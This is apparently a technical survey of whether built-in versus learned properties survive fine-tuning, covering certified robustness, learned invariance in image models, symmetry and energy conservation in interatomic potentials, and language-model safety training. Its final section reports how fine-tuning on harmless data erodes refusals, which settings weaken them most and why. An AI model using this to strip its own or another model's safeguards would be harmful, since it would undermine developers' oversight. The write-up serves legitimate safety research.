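All of this evidence concerns learned robustness. The matching experiment would fine-tune a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 on a new task and measure its certified robust accuracy before and after. A literature search found no such study, though one may exist.

A partly comparable experiment used randomized smoothing, whose Lipschitz bound doesn't depend on the classifier. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) pretrained a network on ImageNet images with various amounts of noise, then fine-tuned it for a single pass on clean CIFAR-100 images. At radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the fine-tuned network had higher certified accuracy than networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, including those trained on noisy images. Fine-tuning couldn't remove the bound, but the tolerance to noise that produced the large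 margins was learned, and much of it evidently survived too. This doesn't contradict the losses in the experiment above, because fine-tuning there lasted 26 passes instead of one.

The work most closely related to built-in bounds is *CertViT*, in which Gupta and Verma (2023) reduce the bound of a trained network. They treat each layer separately, alternating between moving every weight toward zero by a fixed amount and moving the weights back toward values that keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones. They then fine-tune the whole network on its training data to regain accuracy.

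On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, this lowered the bound from 27,000 to 1.9 and accuracy from 84.6% to 81.2%. Certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 0% to 69.1%. For vision transformers, Gupta and Verma first replaced standard attention with squared-distance attention, which has a bound. Of the 14 ImageNet-pretrained models they tried, only the two smallest had any certified images, at 21.7% and 17.3%.

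This is because the margin needed to certify an image is proportional to the bound L. The better of those two models had L = 10.9, so certifying an image at 36/255 takes a margin of √2 · 10.9 · 0.141 = 2.2. The next larger model in the same family had L = 72.9 and would need a margin of 14.6. The largest bounds were above 10¹⁰, even after the procedure had lowered them.

*CertViT* provides only limited evidence about fine-tuning because its last round of training uses the original task and the reduced bound is itself a learned property.

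A direct experiment could train a Cayley network on CIFAR-100 and fine-tune copies of it on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

- with the Cayley map in place and a loss that rewards large margins
- with the map in place and an ordinary loss
- with the matrices exported as plain weights and an ordinary loss

The output layer in the first two versions would need its own constraint. The reference would be a Cayley network trained on CIFAR-10 from the start, because certified accuracy on 100 classes can't be compared directly with certified accuracy on 10. Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on the same data would show how well learned robustness holds up under the same Euclidean attack.

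After each pass through the data, the experimenters would record L, the margins, and certified robust accuracy at several radii. They could also vary the number of retrained layers, as Chen and colleagues did. Repeating the experiment with other constrained layers would be worthwhile, since *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) found clear differences between them, with a design called Sandwich ranking first for ordinary accuracy, ahead of orthogonal layers.

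We know from theory that L stays at 1 in the first two versions and can grow in the third, but margins can shrink in all three. With an ordinary loss, the built-in bound might still yield many certificates at a radius of 36/255 but very few at larger radii, as it did for the network that Prach and Lampert trained for the smallest margins.

### Learned invariance on new images

Experiments on learned invariance have mostly changed the images and kept the weights fixed. Speicher and colleagues built the image dataset Transforms-2D, in which they control every difference between two images. Each image shows one of 61 photographed objects against one of 867 nature scenes, and the network has to name the object. They can alter the object with 18 types of transformation, such as rotation, blurring and hue shifts.

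Their sensitivity score is the average distance between the features of images that differ only in the transformation, divided by the average distance between the features of any two images. It is 0 for a fully invariant network and about 1 if transforming an object changes the features as much as switching to another image.

They trained a separate network for each transformation, then measured its scores on several kinds of image without further training. The last column shows results for networks trained without transformations.

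| Test images | Transformation used in training | Other transformations | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The learned invariance carried over almost completely to new objects, but much less to CIFAR-10 and random patterns. On CIFAR-10, the scores varied by about 0.2 around these averages, which is more than the differences between the columns. A network with exact built-in invariance would score 0 in every row, apart from rounding error.

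Invariance also affected how useful the features were for new tasks. When the features were frozen and only a new output layer was trained, networks pretrained with the new task's transformations did much better than those pretrained with different ones. On CIFAR-10, networks pretrained with the wrong transformations needed roughly 20 times as many pretraining images to make up the difference. Missing invariances hurt performance, while extra ones did so only if they conflicted with the new task.

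Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 images and trained a network to name the CIFAR-10 class, for which the objects were irrelevant. They then froze its features and trained a new output layer to identify which of ten objects had been pasted. The network was right 15% of the time, barely better than guessing, whereas one pretrained on plain CIFAR-10 images reached 56%. The researchers suggest that developers could use this effect to make models harder to adapt to harmful tasks. But that protection would also be learned, and an adversary who can retrain the features might undo it.

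### Which training produces invariance

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how shifting the images affected their features. Random cropping and RandAugment, which applies random combinations of edits, made the features more invariant from the middle layers onward. Horizontal flips and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, made no clear difference. Smaller networks learned more invariance in their intermediate layers than larger ones.

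Even suitable augmentation leaves invariance far from complete. In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, then tested it with the same kinds of change. On a scale where 1 is complete invariance, the deepest layer scored about 0.41, compared with 0.28 without augmentation.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared trained and untrained networks on ImageNet, with and without the standard augmentation. Most of the invariance they found came from the training images rather than the augmentation, which slightly improved invariance to shifts and barely affected invariance to scale. Trained networks were less invariant to rotation and shear than networks with random weights. Fine-tuning on images that seldom vary in orientation might therefore weaken a learned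 rotation invariance unless the new data include rotated copies.

The invariance's location in the network could also matter. When Bruintjes and colleagues rotated handwritten digits in the training data, the rotation scores changed only in the late layers. If this is typical, retraining the last few blocks could remove a learned rotation invariance but leave most of the adversarial robustness intact. Lin and colleagues found that invariance scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Their networks started from random weights, however, so invariance may settle at a different speed during fine-tuning.

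### Frozen features and full fine-tuning

Speicher and colleagues froze the features in most of their experiments because retraining them would have changed the invariance they wanted to study. A new output layer can't change the invariance of frozen features, so these experiments show how well a learned invariance carries over to new images, not whether it survives retraining. Retraining can make a large difference, as in the robustness results, which were 17.7% with frozen features and 0.6% with all layers retrained.

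Speicher and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks for 50 passes over 200 or 2,000 images from Transforms-2D. With 200 images, networks pretrained with the right transformations still did clearly better than the others. With 2,000 images the advantage shrank, which suggests that the other networks had learned the missing invariances.

This experiment tested whether fine-tuning can add an invariance, because the new images contained the transformations that the task required. Model B, by contrast, lost its evenness when the new data lacked the mirrored inputs. Researchers could test that case in an image classifier by taking a network that has learned an invariance, fully fine-tuning it on untransformed images, and comparing its sensitivity scores before and after. They could run the same test on a network with that invariance built in.

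## Fine-tuning experiments and model audits in atomic simulation

Atomic simulation offers the most direct comparison of built-in and learned properties, because some of its models obey a physical law by construction while others learn the same law from data. These models, called interatomic potentials, take the positions and chemical elements of atoms and predict their energy and the forces on them. Rotating a molecule in empty space can't change its energy, so any change in the predicted energy is error, and a researcher can measure it without knowing the true energy.

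Fine-tuning is also routine in this field. A simulation moves the atoms in steps, often of one femtosecond, and recomputes the forces on them at each step. Quantum-mechanical calculations of these forces are too slow for long simulations, so researchers train "universal" potentials on millions of such calculations and then fine-tune them for one material with a few hundred more.

### Which laws models build in and which they learn

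*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many transformed copies of a structure a model would need to learn each symmetry by data augmentation. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues assume that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (Å), roughly a tenth of the length of a chemical bond. An atom 4 Å from its neighbour can lie anywhere on a sphere of area 4π · 4² ≈ 201 Å². Dividing that sphere into squares 0.1 Å wide gives about 20,000 orientations.

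| Change that leaves the energy the same | Copies needed | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, about 3 × 10³² | Built in |
| Shifting a crystal with a 10 Å repeating cell | About 1,000,000 | Built in |
| Rotation | About 20,000 | Built in or learned |
| Inversion, which gives the mirror image | 2 | Built in or learned |

Even the models this field calls unconstrained have built-in symmetry under renumbering the atoms and shifting the whole system. They leave rotational symmetry, mirror symmetry and, in some cases, energy conservation to training.

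Energy conservation depends on how a model computes forces. The true force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, F = −∇E. A model can predict the energy and differentiate it, or it can predict forces directly through a separate output. According to Bigi and colleagues, predicting forces directly is two to three times as fast.

The drawback is that not every set of forces comes from an energy. Suppose the force on an atom at (x, y) is (−y, x). This force always points counterclockwise around the origin, so an atom that goes once around a circle of radius 1 in that direction gains 2π units of energy and returns to where it started. This can't happen if the forces are computed as the slope of an energy, because the energy is the same at the start and end of a loop. The architecture guarantees this for any weights, provided the energy surface is smooth.

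The same property can be tested locally by checking that the change in the force along x when the atom moves along y equals the change in the force along y when it moves along x. In the example, these changes are −1 and 1, so no energy function can produce these forces. A structure of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and the condition must hold for all 4,005 pairs of them. Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach this by data augmentation, so a direct-force model has to learn it from similar structures in its training data.

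### One potential fine-tuned in three ways

In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) fine-tuned the small version of MACE-MP-0, a universal potential, to model a sheet of molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂) with some sulfur atoms missing. MACE builds in rotation and mirror symmetry and computes forces from the energy. In the sheet, a neighbouring sulfur atom can jump into a gap, and universal potentials predict the energy barrier for this jump poorly. The fine-tuning data were 572 quantum-mechanical calculations spread along the path of the jump.

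Naive fine-tuning could change every weight, while LoRA trained only its adapters. Multi-head replay simultaneously trained one output on the new data and another on a sample of the original training data, so the loss still penalised forgetting.

Hänseroth and Dreßler then measured the errors on 200 new MoS₂ configurations and on a crystal of sulfur rings, which is chemically related but was not in the fine-tuning data. They also simulated the sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin for 10,000 steps. Forces are in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å), and the overall score runs from 0 to 1.

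| Model | Force error, MoS₂ | Force error, sulfur | Overall score | Sulfur simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.252 | 0.175 | 0.91 | Completed |
| Naive | 0.055 | 0.501 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.791 | 0.88 | Completed |
| Multi-head replay | 0.151 | 0.578 | 0.99 | Completed |

All three fine-tuned models reproduced the energy barrier, but the naive model's simulation reached 1,960 kelvin within 100 steps and soon produced non-finite coordinates. A user would not have predicted this failure from either ordinary accuracy test, because the naive model had the lowest force error of the three on both MoS₂ and the sulfur crystal.

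The overall score combines fourteen tests against exact laws. Each test measures a deviation d and converts it to a score of exp(−d/λ), where λ is a fixed scale for that test. A perfect result scores 1, and a deviation equal to λ scores 0.37. The overall score is the geometric mean. These are the most informative results:

| Test | Before | Naive | LoRA | Multi-head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
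| Mirror symmetry | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Forces match the slope of the energy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Number of free motions at rest | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Three-atom energy fades with distance | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Response to strain matches response to movement | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Size of thermal vibrations | 0.860 | 0.555 | 0.967 | 0.974 |
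| Smoothness as a bond stretches | 0.992 | 0.642 | 0.201 | 0.984 |

The architecture guarantees the properties in the top three rows, and none of the fine-tuning methods affected them, as expected from the proofs. MACE's trainable parameters are coordinates on the equivariant subspace, so naive fine-tuning could change all of them and the model would still be equivariant.

Not all of the naive model's low scores reflect the loss of a physical law. A cluster of atoms at rest has six motions that leave its energy unchanged, three shifts and three rotations, and every other small displacement should raise the energy. The test divides the score by e for each miscounted motion. The scores of 0.368 and 0.018 equal e⁻¹ and e⁻⁴, which suggests one miscounted motion before fine-tuning and four afterward. In MACE, the six motions leave the energy unchanged whatever the weights are, so the extra ones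 are probably vibrations that have become unstable or now barely change the energy.

The strain test also checks a relation that MACE guarantees, because it derives both stresses and forces from one energy. The naive model failed before that check, while the test was relaxing the crystal to its equilibrium shape. The cell diverged instead, with stresses reaching around 10⁹ eV/Å³. Hänseroth and Dreßler therefore treat the score as a record of that divergence.

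In the three-atom test, one atom moves away from the other two, and the part of the energy that depends on all three together should fade steadily to zero. Hänseroth and Dreßler interpret the naive model's score of 0.000 as evidence of a false interaction that persists at any distance. But MACE connects only atoms within a fixed cutoff of a few ångströms, so it should be unable to represent an interaction beyond that range. Large swings in the energy at shorter distances would give the same score, because the test penalises those too.

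Naive fine-tuning therefore damaged the shape of the energy surface, which MACE had learned from data, but left intact the laws that hold for every surface MACE can represent. Those laws guarantee little, since the simulation failed even though the naive model's forces still exactly matched the slope of its energy. Such forces conserve total energy, but atoms can still speed up as they fall into a false minimum in the surface. Hänseroth and Dreßler make a similar point with the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula that predates machine learning. It scores 0.99 overall but describes real materials poorly.

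LoRA and replay both avoided the collapse, so fine-tuning does not have to destroy learned structure. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, while replay makes the loss penalize departures from the old behavior, much as augmentation does for a learned symmetry. LoRA's energy surface became rough along one stretched bond, but its simulation stayed stable.

The overall score of 0.04 exaggerates the contrast because it is a geometric mean, which is very sensitive to a single score near zero. Two tests account for most of the drop. Without them, the naive model would score about 0.65 and the original about 0.90. With an ordinary average over all fourteen tests, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.94.

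The experiment is also small, with one base model, one material and one fine-tuned model per method. Only one of the four models failed in simulation, and a random ranking would put that model last a quarter of the time. The larger limitation for comparing built-in and learned properties is that MACE builds in all the symmetries tested. Rotation symmetry survived and the learned surface did not, but these are different properties, so a fair comparison would also fine-tune a potential that had learned rotation symmetry.

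### An audit of 64 released potentials

Hänseroth and Dreßler tested potentials with learned symmetry, but only as released, without further fine-tuning. They applied the same fourteen tests to 64 universal potentials, using small structures of ten elements. To test rotational symmetry, they rotated a 13-atom cluster to eight random orientations and compared the predictions. Overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95, although developers report similarly small errors for all these models.

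The families that build in rotation symmetry, such as MACE, GRACE, NequIP, Allegro and SevenNet, scored above 0.98 on rotation and mostly 1.000. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which learn it, scored close to 0. One network can have a very high score for a law it builds in and a low one for a law it does not:

| Model | Rotation | Mirror symmetry | Renumbering, shifts and choice of cell |
|---|---|---|---|
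| MACE-MP-0 (small) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| UMA-M-1p1 | 0.667 | 0.135 | 0.885 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.996 |

DPA-4-Pro and PET-OAM-XL are useful cases because each allows a comparison between a built-in property and one that is not built in, within the same model and so with the same training data, size and numerical precision. DPA-4-Pro enforces rotational symmetry but not mirror symmetry. Mirror symmetry is much easier to teach, since augmentation needs only one extra copy of each structure, but the released model follows it less exactly than rotational symmetry.

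Those low scores still correspond to small errors. The rotation test adds the energy error in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) to the force error in meV/Å and uses the total as d/λ. A total of only 5 scores 0.007, whereas the best fine-tuned model in the MoS₂ series had a force error of 55 meV/Å. DPA-4-Pro's mirror score of 0.035 corresponds to an error of about 0.3% in the predicted stress. The score clearly separates exact from approximate symmetry, but it is a poor measure of whether an approximation is good enough, because totals of 10 and 1,000 both score 0.000.

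A small error can matter if it is always in the same direction. Hänseroth and Dreßler point out that even a weak false shear stress slowly tilts a crystal's cell in a long simulation. For mirror symmetry, they suggest averaging the stress over the structure and its mirror image, which only doubles the computation.

Numerical precision complicates comparisons between models. The median overall score is 0.91 for the 14 models that can run in float64, all from the MACE and DPA families, and 0.71 for the 50 float32 models. Some of that difference comes from the tests, because estimating how forces change as atoms move requires steps of 0.0106 Å in float32 instead of 0.001 Å, which makes the estimate cruder. But rounding can't explain the near-zero rotation scores, because NequIP, Allegro and SevenNet also run in float32 and score at least 0.98.

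EquiformerV2 is an exception. Its design is equivariant under rotation, but its two released versions scored 0.05 and 0.02, probably because the network applies some functions at a finite grid of directions. This breaks the symmetry in the same way that quantization does by restricting values to a grid. A model described as equivariant may therefore not be exactly equivariant in code, which is a good reason to test it.

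### Energy-conserving and direct forces

The ORB-v3 models provide the closest comparison of built-in and learned energy conservation. Two versions share the same underlying network, but one computes forces from the energy and the other predicts them directly. On a test of whether the forces match the slope of the energy, the first scored 0.82 and the second 0.21. If the deviation was similar for all ten elements, those scores correspond to mismatches of about 0.01 and 0.08 eV/Å, respectively.

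The energy-derived version would score 1 in exact arithmetic. Some of its shortfall probably comes from the test, which runs in float32 and estimates the slope from energies at widely spaced points. The smoothness of the energy also affects whether simulations conserve total energy. Some ORB-v3 models limit how many neighbours each atom can have, so the energy jumps slightly when one neighbour replaces another. Hänseroth and Dreßler cite simulations in which the total energy drifted even though such a model computed the forces from its energy.

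Direct-force models learn some energy conservation. ORB-v3 scored highest among them, at 0.21, while the direct eSEN models scored about 0.01. Direct-force models also had the four lowest scores on a test that compares the forces in a simulation with the atoms' kinetic energy. This is expected in theory, because forces that can add energy around a loop prevent the atoms from settling into thermal equilibrium.

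Bigi and colleagues found a similar difference in their PET models, which learn rotation symmetry and have both kinds of force output. They relaxed 256,963 crystal structures to lower energy and checked whether each kept its original symmetry. With a tolerance of 0.01 Å, 70% kept it under energy-derived forces and 16% under direct ones. At 0.1 Å the figures were 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny. On a heat conduction benchmark, the error was 0.119 with energy-derived forces and 0.197 with direct ones. The comparison slightly favors the energy-derived forces, because the last rounds of training gave the direct output only a small weight in the loss.

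They are comfortable letting a model learn rotational symmetry in training, but they are more cautious about energy conservation. They recommend predicting forces directly, rather than deriving them from the energy, mainly in a first stage of training or in simulations that regularly correct the direct forces with energy-derived ones.

### How quickly a model learns rotation

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much a model would gain if its learned symmetry were perfect. They rotate a molecule, predict its forces, and rotate the prediction back. An equivariant model gives the same answer for every rotation. For other models the answers vary, and their average over all rotations, μ(x), is exactly equivariant. The squared error then splits into two parts:

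average squared error = error of μ(x) + spread of the answers around μ(x)

Suppose the true force is 1.0 and the model predicts 1.1 in one orientation and 1.3 in another. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The mean prediction of 1.2 has a squared error of 0.04, and the variance around it adds the remaining 0.01. Imperfect symmetry therefore accounts for 20% of the loss.

Shen and colleagues trained three networks without built-in rotation symmetry, starting from random weights, and tracked the symmetry error's share of the total error. One network predicts forces, one generates protein structures and one removes noise from three-dimensional images of molecules. In all three, the share fell to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For the force model, it fell to 0.1% a quarter of the way through the first pass over 950,000 molecules. It later rose to 0.3%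 because the symmetry error had levelled off while the rest of the error kept shrinking.

They attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. Its symmetry part was much smoother than the rest, with a condition number about 1,000 times lower, so gradient descent could reduce it quickly. They also prove that, for the force model's architecture, the symmetry error grows with the square of the weights' distance from the equivariant subspace, so a small drift away from that subspace during fine-tuning would at first add very little error.

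These results are compatible with near-zero scores in the audit, because a model can fail the audit's rotation test even when perfect symmetry would barely improve its accuracy. If imperfect symmetry accounts for 2% of the squared error, its contribution is √0.02, or 14%, of the typical error. For a model whose forces are off by 50 meV/Å, that is about 7 meV/Å, which alone would reduce the rotation score to 0.001. At a share of 0.1%, the contribution is 1.6 meV/Å and the score is at most 0.2.

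One exception was the protein model, whose share reached about 6% at one stage of the generation process, even after a million steps. Another was the force model when it had only 500 or 5,000 training examples. Its symmetry error fell early on as usual, but then grew as training continued. This second exception is more relevant to fine-tuning because fine-tuning sets are often that small. The MoS₂ set, for example, had 572 examples. However, fine-tuning starts from a model that already has the symmetry, so the error may not grow in the same way.

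### Fine-tuning a model that has learned rotation

Bigi and colleagues fine-tuned PET models with learned rotation symmetry on a dataset more than 1,000 times smaller than the original. The errors in energy and forces were half those of a model trained from scratch on the small dataset. The fine-tuned models came close to their final accuracy after 30 passes through the data when forces were derived from energy and 100 when forces were predicted directly, while training from scratch took 700 or more. Bigi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the symmetry on the large dataset and didn't need to learn it again.

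That explanation is plausible, but for this experiment they report accuracy, not symmetry error before and after fine-tuning. They also used rotated and inverted copies of the data in every training run, including fine-tuning. According to the proofs, a learned symmetry should stay close to intact under that condition, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user fine-tunes on structures in a single orientation. A user could easily do this with a sheet of MoS₂, which a researcher would normally keep flat in the same plane.

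The audit allows a rough before-and-after comparison for mirror symmetry. Developers usually make an OAM model by taking a model trained on the OMat24 dataset and training it further on two more datasets, as Bigi and colleagues did with PET. The audit scored the OMat and OAM versions of two models that don't enforce mirror symmetry. The OAM version scored higher for both eSEN (0.148, up from 0.128) and EquiformerV2 (0.159, up from 0.073). If the OAM versions did start from the released OMat ones, further training on large and varied data kept this learned symmetry about the same or slightly improved it. Training on narrow data could have a different effect.

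Measuring that effect would take little work. Hänseroth and Dreßler ran all fourteen tests on a fine-tuned model in 76 seconds, and the rotation test took only a small part of that time. A researcher could fine-tune a PET model on the 572 MoS₂ structures with and without rotated copies and record the rotation error in meV/Å after each pass. Fine-tuning MACE on the same data would show how much of the measured error comes from rounding.

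Approximate symmetry can affect a simulation even without fine-tuning. At low temperature, titanium is unstable in a cubic arrangement called BCC. Every atom in a perfect BCC crystal has identical surroundings on opposite sides, so an exactly symmetric model predicts zero force on each atom and the crystal keeps its structure. In PET, small asymmetries were enough to move the crystal toward a more stable arrangement. Bigi and colleagues consider this harmless and possibly useful, though it can mislead software that identifies a crystal by its symmetry. Averaging over rotations reduces the asymmetry, but here it only delayed the change.

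### Adapters that preserve rotation symmetry

Full fine-tuning of MACE can't break its rotation symmetry, but an ordinary low-rank adapter can. This is because of how the network stores information about each atom. Some features are scalars, single numbers that rotation doesn't change. Others are vectors, blocks of three numbers that rotate together, or larger blocks of five or seven.

Take an atom with two scalars, s₁ and s₂, and two vectors, v₁ and v₂, which makes eight numbers. An equivariant linear layer may build new vectors only as weighted sums of the old ones:

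v₁′ = b₁₁v₁ + b₁₂v₂

v₂′ = b₂₁v₁ + b₂₂v₂

Each b is a single number that multiplies all three components of a vector. If a rotation R turns v₁ and v₂, the first sum becomes b₁₁Rv₁ + b₁₂Rv₂, which is R applied to the original sum. So the output turns with the input for any values of the b's. A separate 2×2 matrix mixes the scalars. The layer therefore has eight weights, compared with 64 for an unrestricted layer on eight numbers. Vectors can still affect scalars elsewhere in the network, through fixed operations that respect rotation, such as the dot product.

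A plain adapter treats the eight numbers as one list and can mix any of them. For example, it might add 0.1 times the x-component of v₁ to s₁. If v₁ = (1, 0, 0), then s₁ rises by 0.1. After a quarter turn, v₁ is (0, 1, 0) and the adapter adds nothing to s₁. So s₁, which should be a scalar, now depends on the molecule's orientation, and so does any energy the network computes from it.

An equivariant adapter makes the low-rank change inside each small matrix of b's. If p and q are columns of two trainable numbers each, the new matrix is B + pqᵀ. This is another matrix of b's, so the layer remains equivariant whatever training does to p and q. *ELoRA* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind and proved that it preserves equivariance. MACE's *LoRA Fine-tuning* guide describes a similar one. When the software saves the model, it merges the adapter into the original weights,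 leaving the architecture unchanged. The next person to fine-tune the model therefore gets the full guarantee, unlike someone who receives a Cayley network exported as plain matrices.

Jin, Yuan and Tao (2026), in *Magnitude-Modulated Equivariant Adapter for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Equivariant Graph Neural Networks*, restrict the change further with an adapter, MMEA, that only lengthens or shortens each vector and never mixes v₁ with v₂. A small network takes the atom's scalars as input and outputs one factor for each vector. Because the scalars don't change under rotation, neither do the factors, and scaling a vector gives the same result before or after rotating it. But the factors depend on the input, so users can't merge them into the weights and have to keep the adapter in the model.

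Jin and colleagues compared several methods on aspirin, fine-tuning a MACE model for organic molecules on only 50 configurations. The last column gives the force error relative to full fine-tuning.

| Method | Preserves rotation symmetry | Change in force error |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 0% |
| ELoRA | Yes | −23% |
| MMEA | Yes | −31% |
| Plain adapter | No | +10% |
| Output layer only | Yes | +54% |

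They attribute the plain adapter's poor result to its breaking the symmetry. That may be right, but they compare accuracy, and symmetry can't be the only factor. Full fine-tuning also preserves symmetry, but in the table it did worse than ELoRA and MMEA, probably because it had more freedom to overfit 50 examples. ELoRA trains 23% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and MMEA trains 20%.

Other results also suggest that training fewer parameters can improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that ELoRA improved force predictions by an average of 14.4% over full fine-tuning on ten sets of inorganic materials. *Sparsity-promoting Fine-tuning for Equivariant Materials Foundation Model* describes a method that updates about 3% of an equivariant model's parameters and matches or exceeds the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

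The advantage disappears when the new task is far from the original one. When Jin and colleagues took a MACE model trained on inorganic compounds and fine-tuned it for aspirin, full fine-tuning gave the lowest force error. ELoRA's error was 6% higher and MMEA's was 9% higher. All three models remained equivariant up to rounding error, so the choice between them depended on how much of the learned energy surface was worth keeping.

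## Fine-tuning experiments with the safety training of language models

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests during training, and nothing in their architecture makes them do so. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. They then train it much more briefly on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. This later stage, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Researchers have measured what happens to these refusals when people fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes.

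### The first measurements

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on public datasets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

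| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The models still refused most of the requests, but much less reliably than before. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusal more, but extra passes through the data did not always weaken it further. As with Model B's evenness, the new data didn't conflict with refusal but contained nothing to maintain it.

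### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using 100 to 5,000 examples. The harmful answer rate below is the share of harmful test requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. All the fine-tuning data here came from Alpaca.

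| Model and method | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

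Guo and colleagues stress that refusals collapse while general ability declines only mildly. After 100 examples, this describes Qwen well, but Llama had already lost almost a third of its margin over random guessing on MMLU. After 5,000, Llama had lost nearly all of it. The full fine-tuning made five passes over the data at a learning rate that Qi and colleagues had described as more aggressive than the official guidelines. Some of the highest rates of harmful answers therefore come from models whose general ability was also damaged by training.

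The LoRA rows are evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always destroy refusals. Qwen's harmful answer rate rose only 1.8 points after 5,000 examples, and Llama's fell after 100 examples. But Llama's rate reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples, so adapters don't protect every model for long.

### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why harmless data have this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main explanations, which could all be partly right.

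Safety training may mainly change the first few words of an answer, with the rest following from them. When Guo and colleagues made fine-tuned Llama models begin their answers with an apology, the rate of harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without any change to the weights. This fits the explanation, but it's weak evidence that the original refusal mechanism is intact, because any model that predicts text would tend to continue an apology with a refusal.

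They also found that, after fine-tuning, the model's internal scores for refusal words still rose in the late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. The signal to refuse therefore seems to have survived but been outweighed. When they copied the last layer's internal values from the original model into the fine-tuned one, 96.9% of the original preference for refusing came back. This result is less informative than it looks because the last layer's values feed directly into the output, so copying them would restore most of the behavior whatever had caused the change.

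If a small set of weights held the safety training, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should protect it. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. The harmful answer rates are averages over direct requests and three kinds of adversarial prompt.

| Weights frozen during fine-tuning | Harmful answer rate |
|---|---|
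| None | 53.8% |
| The 10% most relevant to safety | 34.0% |
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 50% | 18.4% |
| 10%, after a change of coordinates | 14.7% |

The last row suggests that safety depends on a few directions in weight space, each involving many individual weights. Suppose a neuron has weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 and harmful requests always give it the input (1, 1), so its response is w₁ + w₂ = 2. If we freeze w₁ and fine-tuning lowers w₂ to 0.5, the response falls to 1.5. If we instead freeze the sum of the weights, fine-tuning can still change their difference, for example by moving them to (1.25, 0.75), but the response stays at 2. Consistent with this, Guo and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity in refusing was more concentrated in a single direction per block of weights than its sensitivity in answering science questions (49% against 27%).

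Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training, so a model might return toward its pretrained behavior whenever someone trains it further. If so, more safety training should help a little. Guo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on 10,000 extra examples of refusals, which brought both models' harmful answer rates to zero. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's rate rose to 59.6%, lower than the 75.4% without the extra training, but Qwen's rose to 67.5%, slightly higher than the 63.6% without it. These results don't settle the matter, because 10,000 examples are still very few compared with pretraining. Several groups have now run a better test by including safety training in pretraining itself.

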